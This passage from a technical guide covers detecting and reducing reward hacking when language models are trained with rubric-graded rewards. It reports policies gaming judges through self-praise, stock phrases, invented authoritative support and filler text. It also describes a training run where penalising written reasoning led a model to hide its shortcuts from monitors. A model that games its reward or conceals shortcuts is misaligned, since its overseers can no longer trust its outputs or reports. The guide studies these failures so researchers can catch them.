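It also helps to have a judge compare some answers without a rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the better judge, the panel's rubric score kept pace with the training score while the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. A gold judge that only applies rubrics would have missed the decline.

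Finally, save a checkpoint at every evaluation, because the last policy may not be the best one.

### Watch for the curves to part

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. On the test prompts, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400–600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test answers climbed to 72%. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98.0% over those later steps, so it did not show the decline. In science, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

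A single lower gold score may be noise. Averaging three neighbouring evaluations, as Yang and colleagues did for their plots, helps show whether the decline continues. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good that checkpoint is, so it helps to grade it and the latest checkpoint again on new prompts before choosing one.

The next step is to list the criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, credited 87.7% of the criteria, and the gold judge rejected nearly half of those. The training judge made the opposite mistake on only 2.5% of criteria. Reading a few dozen of the disputed verdicts should show what the policy is wrongly getting credit for.

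Some warning signs can be detected without a judge. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was also lower than in the runs with the remedy described below. Length and entropy can change for good reasons, so a change in either is only a reason to read the answers.

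### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measurement that doesn't require an outside judge, called the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint:

1. Put a test prompt's rubric in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the average again for the same text.
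4. Subtract the first average from the second, then average the differences over 300 prompts.

Suppose the two averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without it. The gap is −0.12, so a typical token is 0.89 times as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much the same answers as it would if it could read the criteria.

This is useful because the untrained policy was good at following a rubric in its instructions. With the rubric in the prompt, the panel gave its answers 75% in medicine and 65% in science, higher than any checkpoint trained with the weaker judge scored without the rubric. The scores with the rubric stayed fairly stable during training with that judge, so the gap compares the policy's answers without the rubric to a steady target.

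In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. These figures somewhat overstate how useful the gap is, because any two measures that improve through much of training will correlate. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end.

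Mahmoud and colleagues also used the gap to choose checkpoints for medical policies of three sizes, all trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the two smaller policies, this method selected the checkpoint that the panel scored highest. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, it selected step 325, although the panel scored the final checkpoint, step 400, highest. The checkpoints chosen this way were at most 0.13 points below the panel's highest score, while those that the training judge scored highest were 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

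The measurement requires 3,000 new answers per checkpoint and two passes to compute their probabilities. It also has a serious limitation, because it only shows how close the policy is to what the rubric specifies. With GPT-OSS-120B as the medical judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained policy. It is sensible to measure the gap often and use the gold judge when the gap stops narrowing, while also collecting some judgments without a rubric on a fixed schedule.

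### Find the onset in the logs

Once the gold score has fallen, researchers can use the training logs to help find which habit caused the drop and when that habit began. Wang and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent saw each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus for the bias. It could read samples, count features, run Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

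The table shows when the hacking began, according to each detector. Claude Code is a general coding agent, here using Claude Opus. The fixed monitor was a model that read three examples, including the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
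| "Feel free", HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| "Empower", VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The best version of the agent used Qwen3.5-plus and was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code was off by 33 with the same Qwen model and by 46 with Opus, so the agent's search procedure seems to matter more than the strength of the model. Each run of the agent used about 1.7 million tokens and cost roughly five cents.

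These results don't show how well the agent would work as an alarm during training. It searched complete logs after training, when the habit was already obvious in the late answers. Wang and colleagues also left out the two runs without hacking, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Each run had one planted bias with visible traces, and a habit such as playing down doubts would be harder to count. The agent's diagnosis can also be wrong when its timing is right, as when it dated the "feel free" habit to within five steps but labelled it mainly as growing length.

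A person can follow the same procedure by hand. They compare early and late high-scoring answers and name a habit that might explain the difference. They then count how often the habit appears at widely spaced checkpoints, find where it starts to spread, and read more answers from the steps around that point. In an unsuccessful trial, an agent using another model compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the "empower" habit to step 631, more than 500 steps late.

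### Reward a different subset of criteria at each step

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria whenever it calculates a reward, so the same trick no longer reliably earns credit at every step. All rollouts for a prompt must share the same subset of criteria, or GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria.

In the feverish baby example, answer A said when to seek care, while answer B earned credit for three smaller points instead. With the full rubric, B always won. If dropout keeps three of the six criteria, there are 20 possible subsets. A wins the ten that include the advice on seeking care, and B wins the other ten. With dropout, training on these two answers would no longer push consistently towards B, but it wouldn't push towards A either.

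Randomly dropping half the criteria halves an answer's average lead, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and adds noise. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. Both average leads fall to 2.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the second only 1.1. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

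The table shows gold scores on the test prompts. "Late" means the average over steps 400–600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
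| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain from dropout was 7.0 points, for the 8-billion-parameter science policy. But that policy still declined by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout reduces the damage from stopping too late, but it doesn't replace monitoring.

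The medical gains are less certain than they look. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. They ran most other settings only once.

Dropout adds almost no overhead because the judge still grades every criterion in one call, and the full score can still be logged. The reward on training prompts barely changed. Dropping 30–50% of criteria worked best overall, while dropping 60% in medicine lowered the late score to 27.7. Dropout may remove a vital criterion from many updates. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested this.

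Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy often survives when another is dropped. One medical rubric, for example, had three separate criteria about an elbow injury becoming rarer after age five. If three such criteria each have an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes each group together, which raises that chance to 50%.

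Block dropout raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and size. The 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary-dropout runs just mentioned. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces that gain to about 0.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. Their simplified version of POW3R had a late medical score of 27.0, below the 28.2 without any remedy. They suspect it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Because they simplified the method, the result may not apply to the original.

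### Add criteria against known tricks

When monitoring reveals a specific trick, the obvious response is to add a criterion that forbids it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which policies fooled rubric judges with stray artifacts and long evaluations of their own answers. *AdvancedIF* therefore adds a fixed set of criteria against such behaviour to its rubrics.

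The new criterion needs enough weight to cancel the reward the policy gains from the trick. Suppose a judge's bias adds 0.5 to the reward when a response praises itself, as in CHERRL. If a criterion against self-praise makes up a sixth of the rubric, it removes at most 0.17, so the policy still gains at least 0.33 by praising itself.

The scoring method also affects how highly a judge scores deceptive answers. *EvoRS* compared several ways of scoring the same answers, including 20 that invented authoritative support or used similar tricks. Those 20 averaged 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 with a rating scale, and 0.42 when the judge started from full marks and deducted points for flaws. Deductions are therefore worth trying for rare but serious faults, although false detections will then do more harm.

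This remedy suits narrow faults that a judge can recognise. In the shopping-assistant experiment, five fixed criteria greatly reduced invented product identifiers, but Ryu and colleagues found that two broad criteria for necessity and correctness did little to reduce bloated answers. Someone also has to notice each exploit and write a criterion for it, and the policy may then learn another.

### Revise the reward as the policy changes

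Several systems write new criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives them by comparing pairs of answers, because rubrics written beforehand can miss behaviour that appears only later. *DR Tulu* adds criteria based on the policy's current answers.

*EvoRS* can change the whole reward, including how the judge scores each criterion and how the scores combine. Every five steps, an agent based on GPT-5.4 reads recent answers with their scores, looks for a fault in the reward and proposes several repairs. The system tests each repair on the same answers and adopts one only if it corrects the fault, preserves the scores of sound answers and still gives different scores to different answers to the same prompt.

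In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with five kinds of reward. Three models graded quality, and a separate audit, which the agent never saw, counted answers with predefined signs of reward hacking.

| Reward | Writing quality | Writing: hacked | Role-play quality | Role-play: hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
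| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| *DR Tulu*'s method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics based on answer pairs | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Compared with fixed rubrics, updating only the criteria reduced hacking in writing but increased it in role-play. EvoRS had the least hacking in both tasks. It also scored highest on quality in both, by a large margin in role-play but only half a point in writing.

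Two further runs help explain the role-play result. When the agent could change only the criteria, quality reached 61.2. When the researchers used the final reward from a successful run unchanged from the start, quality was 60.6, slightly below the untrained policy. The sequence of repairs therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the final reward. But the researchers adapted the rival methods to their own training setup, and *DR Tulu*'s method was originally designed for research reports.

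This requires a strong model to analyse the run every five steps, plus repeated judging to test its proposals. Frequent updates can also be wasteful. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* examined a model that alternated on a fixed schedule between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. At five checkpoints, between 27% and 44% of the test prompts provided no training signal because every rollout received the same reward. The share was highest at the last checkpoint.

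The paper's own system, RACE, first checks why the rewards are equal. If the answers are nearly identical, it leaves those prompts out of the update. If the answers differ, it saves them to train the rubric writer. It switches to that training only when high, equal rewards persist. The check is also useful when revising rubrics by hand, because new criteria can't separate nearly identical answers.

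RACE's way of improving rubrics can preserve reward hacking, though. It takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards a new rubric for separating them in the same order. If the old rubric put a hacked answer on top, the new one is rewarded for keeping it there. The gold judge should therefore check the order before a rubric writer is trained on such pairs.

### Use a stronger judge or a stronger KL penalty

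A better training judge is the most direct remedy when the gold judge rejects much of the credit the policy earns. It greatly reduced the exploitation rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out.

A good judge need not be very large. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges on medical answers before training, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of verdicts, close to the 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. The same test can also identify very poor judges. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of verdicts and wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of all verdicts.

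A weak KL penalty may achieve little. Mahmoud and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 in all their runs, and the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini still exploited it. A stronger penalty can prevent useful learning, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. If the penalty mostly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, saving checkpoints and stopping when the gold score peaks may give a similar result, with no need to guess a coefficient in advance.

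### Keep one measurement fixed

Changing the rubric during training makes the results harder to interpret. If the reward rises from 0.70 at step 100 to 0.75 at step 300, the policy may have improved, or the newer rubric may be easier. Rewards from two runs with separately revised rubrics are also on different scales.

Rubric Dropout mostly avoids this because the full rubric stays the same, so the system can log the full-rubric score at every step. If the rubric is rewritten during training, every checkpoint needs to be graded on a fixed set of test prompts and criteria that the rubric writer never sees. Measuring the self-internalisation gap also requires a fixed rubric, because otherwise a change in the gap might come from the new rubric text.

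Criteria that change during training are also harder to audit. A reviewer can read a fixed rubric before training and know what the policy will earn credit for. A system that may revise its reward every five steps could produce 120 versions in a 600-step run. Developers should save each version with its dates of use, the answers that prompted the change and the results of any tests, so that someone can later work out which version rewarded a given habit. A person should approve any change to a safety criterion.

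### Do not penalise the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this text sometimes shows that the model is taking a shortcut. Developers may be tempted to lower the reward when it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning.

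The penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty would have seemed to work if judged by how often the model mentioned shortcuts, but it had mainly made the shortcuts harder to detect. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

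The same accident could happen with a rubric if the software passes the judge the whole output instead of only the final answer. Criteria against known tricks make this more likely, because a judge may find the trick in the reasoning and mark the answer down. Checking the exact text the judge receives before training begins can catch this mistake. Reading the reasoning to monitor the run is still worthwhile, as long as the findings don't feed into the reward, but it won't catch everything. Wang and colleagues' fixed monitor read the reasoning and still missed three of the six planted biases.

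### Checklist

- Keep test prompts and their criteria out of training, and check for overlap.
- Confirm that the training judge sees only the prompt, the rubric and the final answer.
- Have a gold judge from another model family grade saved checkpoints, both with and without a rubric.
- Track answer length, entropy and the self-internalisation gap between those evaluations.
- If the gold score keeps falling while the proxy rises, pause and return to the best checkpoint.
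- Find the habit that spread, and read answers from before and after it appeared.
- Replace the judge if it gave undeserved credit, or change the criteria if they missed the fault.
- Consider dropping 30–50% of the criteria at each step, but exempt the vital ones.
- Save every version of the reward, and compare all checkpoints on one fixed test.
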